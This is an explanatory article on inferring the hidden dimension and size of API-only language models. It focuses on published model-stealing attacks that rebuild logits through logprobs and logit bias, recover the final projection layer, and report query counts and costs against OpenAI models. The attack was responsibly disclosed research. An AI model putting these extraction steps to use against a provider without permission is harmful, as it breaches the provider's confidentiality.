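# Inferring the hidden size and parameter count of API-only language models

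## What model size means and what an API shows

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets the values of its parameters, the numbers it uses to turn input into output, and a model's size usually means how many parameters it has. The publicly known count for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is 175 billion. When GPT-4 followed in March 2023, Virtualization Review (2023) wrote that OpenAI had not released "even the most basic details", including the parameter count. Developers of the strongest commercial models now usually keep such details secret.

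Customers use an API-only model through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes requests over the internet and returns text, while the parameters stay on machines the customer can't access. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model because the developer publishes them, but an outsider has to infer the size of an API-only model from its output, response time and price. Following one prediction through the network helps show what each of these is evidence of.

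### From text to probabilities

Suppose a user sends the words "The capital of France is". A tokeniser splits them into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each usually a word or part of one. Every token belongs to a fixed list, the vocabulary, and has its own vector, a list of numbers that may be several thousand long. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step that mixes some information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward network that then transforms each vector separately. Every layer changes the vectors' values but not their length, which is called the hidden dimension, the width or the embedding size.

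After the last layer, the vector at the final position (the one above "is") carries what the network has computed about the next token. The projection matrix, the model's final layer, turns this hidden vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write *h* for the hidden dimension and *l* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so that the projection matrix **W** has *l* rows and *h* columns. With **g** for the hidden vector, the logits **z** and the probabilities *p* are

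$$
\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{g}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{z_j}}
$$

The second formula is the softmax function. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the original logits each lowered by 2.41. Anyone who sees the logprobs therefore knows the logits, except for one unknown constant per prediction.

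The system then picks a token according to these probabilities, most likely "Paris", adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next token. Long answers are slow because each token needs its own run, and the speed at which tokens arrive depends partly on how much work each run takes.

In real models, *l* is far larger than *h*. Carlini and colleagues cite LLaMA, a family of open-weight models from Meta with hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. A few thousand numbers therefore determine tens of thousands of logits, which makes it possible to infer the hidden dimension from output scores.

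### Width, depth and two parameter counts

The model size given in headlines is normally the total number of parameters, meaning all the learned numbers in the model, not the hidden dimension, or width. Two models of equal width can differ greatly in depth, the number of layers. The compute needed to process a token depends on the active parameters, which are those the model uses for that token.

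In a dense model the distinction hardly matters, since every token passes through the whole network. The largest of the original LLaMA models, LLaMA 65B, is dense. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network in most of its layers with many smaller ones, the experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published at the end of 2024, has 256 such experts in each MoE layer. Its router picks eight for each token, and one further expert handles every token. Published configurations make the two models easy to compare:

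| | LLaMA 65B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | dense | mixture of experts |
| Hidden dimension | 8,192 | 7,168 |
| Layers | 80 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 65 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 65 billion | 37 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 has a smaller hidden size and fewer layers than LLaMA 65B. It has ten times as many parameters in total, but uses little more than half as many per token. Which model is larger depends on the quantity being compared. An estimate for a closed model means little unless its author states which quantity it refers to, and many figures are quoted without that information.

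Recovering only the final layer of LLaMA 65B would reveal 0.4 percent of the model, since its projection matrix has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million. Carlini and colleagues value the width mainly because it "is often correlated with" the total parameter count. That is a fair description of dense models of conventional shape, but the two models here show that the correlation can fail badly when a model uses mixture-of-experts layers.

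### What an API customer can observe

Every customer sees the text, which is useful evidence because it shows what a model has memorised. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, makes the strictest assumption, that a tester can only submit prompts and read the answers. He argues that total parameters limit how much a network can store, so accurate recall of books or facts sets a lower bound on the total. In an MoE model, this bound plausibly applies to the total rather than the active count, because an expert that is idle for one token can still store information used for another. Factors the tester cannot see complicate the inference, including the training data, the amount of instruction tuning and any hidden system prompt that the provider adds.

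Some APIs also return scores. No production service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits, but several returned logprobs for the few highest-scoring tokens. Several also offered a logit bias, a setting that adds a number chosen by the customer to a token's logit before the softmax. In the toy example, a bias of 3 on the last token raises its logit from 0 to 3 and its probability from 0.090 to 0.665. The setting is meant for encouraging or forbidding particular words, but customers can also use it to push almost any token into the short list of scores that the API returns, and so read a number that would otherwise stay hidden. OpenAI's API, as Carlini and colleagues described it in early 2024, accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens at a time. Of the evidence on the list, only these scores can give an exact figure for the hidden dimension. They have become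 scarce, and in May 2026 Nikolić wrote that providers typically return text without token probabilities.

Without the provider's cooperation, a customer can measure the delay before an answer starts and the rate at which tokens then arrive. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 output tokens a second. The arrival rate is evidence mainly about active parameters, because the hardware has to use those parameters for each new token and can skip the idle experts. The initial delay is a poorer guide, because a small model that reasons at length may take longer to start answering than a large one that answers at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reasoning models that can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond.

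Developers publish prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. Price is evidence of what a model costs to serve, and of its size only through that cost. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's price list from December 1, 2026, when OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Sol is very probably the larger model, but the list doesn't show that it is twenty times larger. On the same list, OpenAI charged one and a half times the normal output rate for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, even though the same model answered them.

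Speed and price can both change while the parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 per million output tokens, with a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. An outsider who mistook the two modes for two models would conclude from speed that the fast one was smaller and from price that it was larger. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which opened to developers in November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), is an even plainer case. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that it launched at 2 dollars for input and 10 for output, and that these rates will double when the introductory offer ends.

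Two product names can also refer to the same set of parameters. Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos as separate products but states that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI attaches dates to particular versions of its models, which lets testers record exactly which version they measured. However, OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to stop answering API requests on December 11, 2026, after which outside customers cannot repeat a measurement on them through that API.

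Carlini and colleagues mention two other ways to find a model's size that are not on this list. Work from 2021 compared models' benchmark scores with those of models of known size. This method becomes less reliable over time because better data and training raise scores without adding parameters. The other method is an attack that recovers the sizes of a network's hidden layers, but the attacker's program must run on the same server as the model, and ordinary API customers don't have that access.

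### What developers disclose, and who wants to know

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI calls the model "Transformer-style" but declines to give further details of its architecture, its size, its hardware or its training compute. OpenAI cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and says it plans to share more with third parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. At the launch, Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Fortune (2023) that increased size seemed to explain part of the improvement, but he did not say how large the model was. Google also withheld details that year. Carlini and colleagues quote a notice in its PaLM 2 report that "model size and architecture" were withheld from external publication.

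More recent documents tend to omit model size without comment. The data and training section of OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers data filtering and reinforcement learning in three short paragraphs, without giving a parameter count or describing the architecture. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 earlier that year, the education company DeepLearning.AI listed their parameter count and architecture as undisclosed in its write-up, *Behold Mythos!* The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in Anthropic's November card for the 5.2 versions and the earlier summaries. The best recent evidence for Google is a more general statement by Nikolić, who tested closed models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in May 2026 and wrote that developers almost always keep the total parameter count secret.

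The competitive reason for withholding a model's size is easy to believe. A rival who knows that a model gets its results from 100 billion parameters rather than a trillion learns that the advantage lies in data or method, and roughly what it would cost to serve something similar. The safety reason is weaker, at least for size alone. Carlini and colleagues explain it as the worry that attackers do better with more information. They accept that knowing the final layer might help with future attacks, but they present this only as a possibility. Nikolić suspects a motive that OpenAI did not list: a published size would let outsiders check what a provider's service costs to run.

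Customers care about model size because it drives both price and delay. When a closed model of unknown size beats an open one, researchers cannot tell whether better algorithms, better data or scale made the difference. Neither group needs great precision. Nikolić points out that telling a model of 30 billion parameters from one of 32 billion has little practical value, and that the gaps worth detecting start at around 40 percent. Regulators care because some laws attach duties to models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, and parameter count is one of the main inputs to an outsider's estimate of it.

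## Why output scores reveal the hidden dimension

LLaMA 7B computes its 32,000 logits from a hidden vector of only 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't vary freely. They satisfy the same 27,904 linear equations (32,000 minus 4,096) for every prompt. An outsider who collects enough outputs can find the hidden dimension by counting the independent directions in which the logits vary.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) described this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, which examined whether language models were expressive enough. They argued that the true next-word probabilities of a language change with context in far more independent ways than a few hundred hidden numbers can represent. If so, a model with a hidden size that small must get the probabilities wrong in some contexts, however good the rest of its network is. In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues and, concurrently, Finlayson,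 Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, were the first to use this limit to measure API-only models.

### The rank argument

The proof needs only the formula for the final layer, **z** = **Wg**. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. If **w**₁ to **w**ₕ are the columns of **W**, then

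$$
\mathbf{z} = g_1\mathbf{w}_1 + g_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + g_h\mathbf{w}_h
$$

A new prompt changes the amounts *g*₁ to *g*ₕ but not the columns, which are fixed parameters of the model. Every logit vector the model can produce is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns. The set of all such mixtures is a subspace whose dimension is the number of linearly independent columns, which is at most *h*.

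A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 makes this concrete. Let its projection matrix be

$$
\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

and suppose three prompts give the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The logits are then (1, 2, 3, 0), (3, 1, 4, 5) and (−1, 3, 2, −5). An outsider who sees only these three lists can try to build the last one as *a* times the first plus *b* times the second. The scores of the first two tokens require *a* + 3*b* = −1 and 2*a* + *b* = 3, so *a* = 2 and *b* = −1. With these multipliers, the other two scores have to be 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 and 2 × 0 − 5 = −5, and they are. If four logits could take any values, such a match would be a remarkable coincidence. Further prompts would only produce more mixtures of the same two lists, so the outsider concludes that the hidden dimension is 2 without ever seeing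 **W** or a hidden vector.

In the general version, the logits from *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix **Q**. If **H** is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then **Q** = **WH**. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, and Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank of **Q** is never more than *h*. It equals *h* when both **W** and **H** have rank *h*. The hidden vectors then span all *h* dimensions, so linear combinations of the observed outputs give every output that **W** can produce. These outputs form a space of exactly *h* dimensions because the columns of **W** are independent.

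The tester controls some of the conditions for the rank to reach *h*. **H** can't have rank *h* unless there are at least *h* prompts, and the tester must see scores for at least *h* tokens. The method would fail on a model that predicts single characters from an alphabet of a few dozen, because the rank couldn't exceed the size of the alphabet. The rank could also fall short because of the model itself, if its hidden vectors stayed inside a smaller subspace for every prompt or if some columns of **W** were redundant. Carlini and colleagues consider both very unlikely, but only experiments can show whether either happens.

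The argument holds however the network computes **g**, so it applies to mixture-of-experts models as well as dense ones. For the same reason, the rank can't be used to infer the number of layers or experts.

### Why log-probabilities serve as well

APIs that return scores usually return logprobs, which equal the logits minus an unknown constant that varies by prompt. In the toy model, the first output has logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and logprobs of about (−2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44), so its constant is 3.44. The constants for the other two outputs are 5.42 and 3.33. The third output's logits equal twice the first's minus the second's, but the constants don't follow this relation, so the same combination of logprobs differs from the third output's logprobs by 1.87 in every entry.

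The error is the same for all four tokens, however, so it matters little. Adding a constant to every token's score in an output can only introduce one new direction, in which all the scores rise equally. Yang and colleagues prove that such shifts change the rank by at most 1, no matter how many outputs there are.

Finlayson and colleagues remove even this small uncertainty with the centred log-ratio transform, which subtracts the average logprob from each logprob. For a vocabulary of *l* tokens,

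$$
\operatorname{clr}(\mathbf{p})_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\log p_j
$$

The first output's logprobs average −1.94, and subtracting that from each gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5). Subtracting 1.5, the average of the original logits, from each logit gives the same numbers. The unknown constant cancels because it shifts the average by the same amount as each entry. After this centring, twice the first output minus the second again equals the third.

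Centring is also linear, so it cannot increase the dimension of the space of possible logits. It can lose a direction only if some hidden vector would give every token the same score. Finlayson and colleagues state the result as a theorem about the probabilities. If "adding" two distributions means multiplying them token by token and rescaling the result to sum to 1, the probabilities lie in a subspace of dimension *h*. The softmax is then a linear map that discards only a constant added to every logit.

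The tester doesn't need scores for the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues note that any set of more than *h* tokens is enough unless the chosen rows of **W** have a lower rank, which is unlikely. For LLaMA 65B, which has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this cuts the number of scores from about 262 million to about 67 million. With a production API, testers first had to rebuild these scores from many biased requests.

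### Counting directions despite rounding

Computers store logits with limited precision, sometimes using as few as 16 or 8 bits per number in production models. Rounding moves each output slightly out of its subspace, so a strict count of independent columns would equal the number of outputs. A useful count must exclude directions that exist only because of rounding.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) separates the two kinds. It factors the matrix of outputs as

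$$
\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^{\top}
$$

where the columns of **U** are perpendicular directions in the space of logits and **Σ** holds one number for each direction, its singular value, from largest to smallest. A singular value measures how strongly the collected outputs extend in that direction. With perfect arithmetic, a matrix of rank *h* has exactly *h* singular values above zero.

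The three outputs of the toy model have singular values of 8.03, 6.29 and 0. If an error changes the last logit from −5 to −4.99, the singular values become 8.02, 6.29 and 0.0017. The third value is no longer zero, but the drop to it is still obvious, since the first value is only 1.3 times the second while the second is more than 3,000 times the third.

Carlini and colleagues use this drop to estimate the hidden dimension. They send *n* random prompts, with *n* larger than the hidden dimension could plausibly be, and compute the singular values. They then divide each value by the next and take the position of the largest ratio as their estimate, so the tester doesn't have to choose a cutoff between small and large singular values. Yang and colleagues instead use a cutoff calculated from the expected rounding error.

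Measuring the hidden dimension requires more prompts than the dimension itself. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value was substantial because the outputs were still linearly independent, so a tester could conclude only that the hidden dimension was at least as large as the number of prompts. With more prompts, the number of substantial values stayed at 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues recommend collecting about 1,000 more outputs than the hidden dimension, which in practice means continuing until the number of substantial values stops rising.

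Faulty outputs increase the apparent dimension. If a bug or a failed request corrupts a list of scores, that list will usually be linearly independent of the others, so a hundred such lists can add up to a hundred to the apparent dimension. The apparent dimension will be too low if the hidden vectors don't span their whole space.

### Tests on models of known size

Yang and colleagues made the earliest measurements, using log-probabilities from small recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A network with an embedding size of 400 produced a matrix of rank 400. A variant with an embedding size of 280, which blended several hidden vectors before the softmax, produced a matrix of rank 280. They also built a network meant to escape this limit by averaging 15 separate probability distributions. Its embedding size was also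 280, but its matrix had rank 9,981. The proof doesn't cover this kind of model because an average of probabilities is not a linear function of any one hidden vector. The method requires a single linear final layer followed by a single softmax, which ordinary transformers have.

Carlini and colleagues tested six open-weight transformers, reading the full logits directly:

| Model | True hidden dimension | Measured |
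|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Three of the estimates are exact and two are low by one. Finlayson and colleagues ran their own version on several smaller Pythia models, with hidden dimensions between 512 and 1,024, using single-token prompts. The singular values dropped at the true dimension for each model. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same dimension from the same number of prompts when they compressed LLaMA 7B from 16 bits per parameter to 8 and then to 4. This is reassuring for work on commercial services, whose providers may compress their models to save money.

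GPT-2 Small is the exception, with an estimate 11 below its true hidden size of 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 prompts and applied SVD directly to the hidden vectors, which an API customer can't see. At the default precision, the vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. At 64-bit precision they spanned all 768, but the dozen or so weakest directions had far smaller singular values than the rest. The model makes almost no use of 11 of its dimensions, so at the default precision they are lost in rounding error. One of the two conditions for the rank to equal the hidden size had failed, and the rank accurately measured the number of dimensions the model effectively used.

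The measured width of 757 is only 1.4 percent below the true width, too small an error to matter for an estimate of model size. But it shows that even a clean measurement is a lower bound on the width in the model's specification. Correcting 757 to a rounder number is unreliable because there are several candidates. The next power of two, 1,024, is much further from the true width than 757 is.

### Telling LayerNorm from RMSNorm

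The same scores can reveal a detail of the network's design. Almost every language model with a published architecture rescales its hidden vector just before the final layer, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. One common method is RMSNorm, which divides the vector **x** by the root mean square of its entries:

$$
\operatorname{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} x_i^2}}
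$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The other common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry. In both cases the model may then multiply each entry by a learned factor and add a learned bias vector.

Subtracting the mean removes one dimension. The vector (1, 2, 6), for example, becomes (−2, −1, 3). The entries of every centred vector add up to zero, so the last is determined by the others, and all the vectors that LayerNorm centres lie in a subspace of dimension *h* − 1. This alone would make the method undercount by one, but the bias vector normally restores the missing dimension by shifting every hidden vector by the same amount in a direction outside that subspace. Carlini and colleagues found such a bias in all the LayerNorm models they surveyed.

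A tester can undo the shift. Subtracting one output from all the others cancels the bias, since

$$
\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{z}_0 = \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{g}_i - \mathbf{g}_0)
$$

The model uses LayerNorm if the count then falls from *h* to *h* − 1, and RMSNorm if it stays at *h*. Carlini and colleagues saw the expected fall in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, and none in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. Subtracting a single output always worked at 32-bit precision. At lower precision, they had to subtract the average of all the outputs instead, and to compute that average in low precision before switching to 64 bits for the SVD.

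The test might have been detecting bias terms instead of LayerNorm, because every open model with RMSNorm that they knew of had no biases. They checked this on Gopher-7B, a DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with biases and whose architecture is public although its parameters are not. The count didn't fall, which supports their interpretation that the test detects LayerNorm.

### Recovering the projection matrix

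The SVD that gives the width also gives most of the final layer. The first *h* columns of **U** span the same subspace as the columns of **W**. Carlini and colleagues show that the first *h* columns of **UΣ** equal **WG**, where **G** is an invertible *h* × *h* matrix that the attacker doesn't know.

The toy model shows what this uncertainty means. An outsider could take the first two outputs as the columns of a projection matrix:

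$$
\tilde{\mathbf{W}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{W}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

With this matrix, the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) reproduce all three outputs exactly. The outsider has a working final layer, but in different coordinates from the original.

To test the recovery on the six open models, Carlini and colleagues used the true **W** to compute the best possible **G**, then measured how far the aligned matrix still differed from **W**. The root-mean-square error per entry was between 0.00003 and 0.0006. A randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02, 33 times the worst of these results. Only someone who already has the true matrix can do this alignment, so the test shows how accurately the method recovers the subspace but doesn't help an attacker find **G**.

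Normalisation also lets an attacker narrow down the unknown matrix **G**. RMSNorm gives every hidden vector nearly the same length before it applies the learned factors and bias, so the vectors lie on a sphere. A linear map stretches a sphere into an ellipsoid. The outputs therefore lie on an ellipsoid inside their *h*-dimensional subspace, and its shape shows how strongly the final layer stretches each direction. An attacker who fits an ellipsoid to the outputs can correct the stretching and reduce **G** to a rotation or reflection, which leaves roughly half of its *h*² unknowns.

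This is much harder than finding the width. The equation of an ellipse in the plane has five unknown coefficients, and its equivalent in *h* dimensions has *h*(*h* + 3)/2. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, this requires about 8.4 million outputs, while finding the width takes slightly more than 4,096. Solving the equations takes time proportional to the sixth power of *h*, so doubling *h* multiplies the time by 64. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

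*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), reports that the original fitting method sometimes returned a surface that wasn't an ellipsoid, because the constant *ε* leaves hidden vectors slightly inside the sphere. An algorithm restricted to ellipsoids solved this. On a model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64, it accurately recovered the ellipsoid's stretching and rotation. They then timed the fitting in up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors. By extrapolation, fitting a typical model of 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They warn against taking that figure literally, but the fitting would still be impractically slow even if the estimate were considerably too high. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, the outputs alone would cost more than $16 million. They leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

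Even unlimited outputs and computing time would leave the rotation unknown. If **O** is a rotation, **O**ᵀ reverses it. Replace **W** with **WO**ᵀ and every hidden vector **g** with **Og**, and the logits become

$$
\mathbf{W}\mathbf{O}^{\top}\mathbf{O}\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{g}
$$

In the toy model, a quarter turn changes the hidden vector (1, 2) to (−2, 1) and the rows of **W** to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 2), but the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0. Carlini and colleagues prove that a real transformer can also be rotated without changing its outputs. They rotate what each layer adds to the hidden vector and adjust the weights that read from it, so that the changes cancel. Normalisation doesn't interfere because a rotation leaves lengths unchanged, although with LayerNorm the rotation must also preserve the direction that centring removes. The original and rotated models give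 identical outputs for every prompt, so nobody can tell from the outputs which one is behind the API.

Estimating size requires none of this extra work. The subspace alone gives the width, so a customer who wants only that number can stop after the first SVD.

### What lies beneath the last layer

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the outputs don't contain enough information to remove the recovered layer and repeat the procedure on the one below. The evidence is a single study by an independent researcher, using toy networks with a hidden dimension of 64, built so that every quantity is known.

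The main toy network has one feed-forward block before its final layer. Its inputs vary in only 8 of the 64 directions. The block multiplies each input by a matrix **W**₁, passes the result through 32 nonlinear neurons, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the original input. The network then normalises the sum and applies the projection matrix.

SVD gave a dimension of 40 for this network, 8 from the input and 32 from the neurons, although the hidden vector has 64 entries. Nothing in the singular values indicated a problem. The same failure occurs in GPT-2 Small, but is far more severe here. Khilar then estimated how many directions the hidden vectors vary in within a small neighbourhood, and found 7 or 8. The two numbers differ because the neurons bend the set of hidden vectors. Similarly, a point on a circle can move only along the curve, but the whole circle needs two dimensions. A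 large gap between the two numbers is therefore a sign that a nonlinear block has spread a small amount of variation over many directions.

An outsider cannot recover most of the block's internal parameters. **W**₁ has 32 × 64 = 2,048 entries, but the inputs use only 8 of the 64 directions. Changing how **W**₁ acts on the other 56 affects no output, which leaves 32 × 56 = 1,792 numbers, or 87.5 percent of the matrix, undetermined. This percentage is not an estimate for a commercial transformer, because it depends on the choice of 8 input directions. Inputs that filled all 64 would remove this source of ambiguity, and the six tests on open models suggest that real hidden vectors fill nearly all of their space, at least at the final layer.

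Khilar's other construction is more general. It adds two neurons that receive identical inputs and gives their outputs opposite signs, so their contributions always cancel. The block now has 34 neurons instead of 32, but every output is the same as before. This works in any feed-forward block of this kind, because it doesn't depend on the toy's size or its restricted inputs. Training is unlikely to produce such exact pairs, but output scores can never prove an exact parameter count, because a larger model with neurons that have no net effect could always have produced the same scores.

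Khilar presents the mathematics as classical and does not claim an impossibility theorem for realistic architectures. An attacker who assumes a standard design with no idle parts might still learn something about deeper layers.

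## Measurements on OpenAI's models in early 2024

Finding a model's hidden dimension, *h*, requires scores for more than *h* tokens on more than *h* prompts. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens at each step, but it also accepted a logit bias, which two research teams used to reconstruct the missing scores.

Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs behind products like ChatGPT. They built a proof of concept in November and warned the affected companies in December. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, queried OpenAI's API between February 1 and 19, 2024. OpenAI changed the API less than two weeks later, on March 3, in response to the December warning.

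### Reading a logit outside the top five

Let *R* be the most likely token after some prompt, and *i* a token too unlikely to appear among the five. The tester sends the prompt with a large bias *B* on token *i*. This lifts *i* into the list, so the API returns logprobs for both tokens. Within one answer, every logprob equals the token's logit, including any bias, minus the same constant *C*:

$$
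y_R = z_R - C, \qquad y_i = z_i + B - C
$$

The tester knows *B* but not *C*. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *C*:

$$
z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B
$$

Carlini and colleagues print this formula with −*B*, which contradicts their own definitions. Finlayson and colleagues derive a version with the sign shown here.

In the four-token toy model from the previous section, the first output had logits of 1, 2, 3 and 0. An API that showed only the top two tokens would never show the fourth. Adding a bias of 5 to that token changes the logits to 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the API then returns log probabilities of −0.19 for the fourth token and −2.19 for the third, which is the reference token *R*. Subtracting the fourth token's value from the third's gives −2, and adding the bias of 5 gives 3, the true gap between the two original logits. Repeating this for the other tokens gives every logit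 relative to *R*. The tester can set the logit of *R* to zero.

Because *R* has the highest logit before any bias, it stays in the top five as long as the tester biases no more than four other tokens. One query therefore yields four logits. When Carlini and colleagues checked the method against known logits, the recovered values matched them to 23 bits on average.

A reference token takes up one of the five returned places, so both teams worked out how to do without one. Subtracting the five returned probabilities from one gives the probability left for the rest of the vocabulary, which together with the known bias determines the missing constant. But a large bias gives the five tokens almost all the probability, so the calculation depends on a tiny remainder that is lost to rounding. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, this version needed 0.64 queries per logit instead of the expected 0.2,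 because they sometimes had to repeat a query with a different bias, and it recovered only 11.5 bits. Finlayson and colleagues found the same instability and also went back to using a reference token.

Until 2023, OpenAI's API could return logprobs for every token of the prompt, so one long prompt yielded many outputs. After OpenAI removed that option, Carlini and colleagues still got several outputs per request by making the model repeat itself. They gave one token a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model kept producing the first token, and each repetition made a longer prompt for which the API listed the same five tokens. With ten repetitions, one request yields 40 logits for 11 tokens of text, compared with four logits for two tokens when the model produces the token once.

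### How many queries the width requires

OpenAI's newer models have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. At four logits per query, reading the whole vocabulary takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, the full set of outputs would take more than 100 million queries.

The width alone is far cheaper, because slightly more than *h* tokens are enough. With one prediction per query, the minimum is about

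$$
h \text{ prompts} \times \frac{h}{4} \text{ queries per prompt} = \frac{h^2}{4}
$$

The minimum number of queries for a hidden dimension of 4,096 is 4.2 million. For 1,024 and 2,048, the widths that Carlini and colleagues found for OpenAI's ada and babbage, the minimums are 262,144 and 1,048,576. They report using fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 4 million for babbage. These upper bounds are 7.6 and 3.8 times the respective minimums.

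A tester doesn't know *h* beforehand, so collecting some extra data is unavoidable. Two million queries would cover about 2,800 tokens on each of 2,800 prompts, and four million would cover 4,000 tokens on each of 4,000 prompts. Finlayson and colleagues describe a procedure that needs no advance guess. It adds one prompt and one token at a time, and stops once the rank is 100 less than the number of outputs.

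The bill depends on tokens as well as queries. The shortest query has one token of input and one of output. Some models add a few more tokens to every request. Carlini and colleagues counted seven for gpt-3.5-turbo, so they paid for nine tokens instead of two to get each set of four logits.

### Results on five models

Carlini and colleagues measured five models that OpenAI was offering on January 1, 2024, chosen because these were the only production models they had advance permission to test. The five were ada and babbage from the GPT-3 family, babbage-002, and two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model family then behind ChatGPT. The costs below are in US dollars, and the error is the root-mean-square difference per entry between the recovered final layer and the true one.

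| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries for the dimension | Cost of the dimension | Cost of the final layer | Error in the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) | no figure |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | no figure |
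| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | no figure |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. This is much stronger evidence than the tests on open-weight models, because the method had to work through a commercial API, with reconstructed scores, on models whose size the testers did not know. For the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, however, the public must rely on the word of the researchers and OpenAI, because OpenAI asked the team not to publish those widths. They can't be inferred from the bound on queries either, since 40 million single-prediction queries would be enough for any width up to about 12,600.

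The evidence for recovering the whole final layer is weaker. Carlini and colleagues write that this attack also worked on all five models, but they state in the notes to their results that they did not carry it out on babbage-002 or the gpt-3.5-turbo models, to protect the weights. They measured errors only for ada and babbage. Both errors are close to the largest in their tests on open models and, like those, show only that they had found the right subspace.

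Babbage-002 is a quarter narrower than babbage, despite their similar names. OpenAI had never confirmed the size of either model.

The test for LayerNorm was positive on the saved logprobs from ada and babbage. Carlini and colleagues couldn't run it on the gpt-3.5-turbo models because they had deleted those models' logprobs before they thought of the test.

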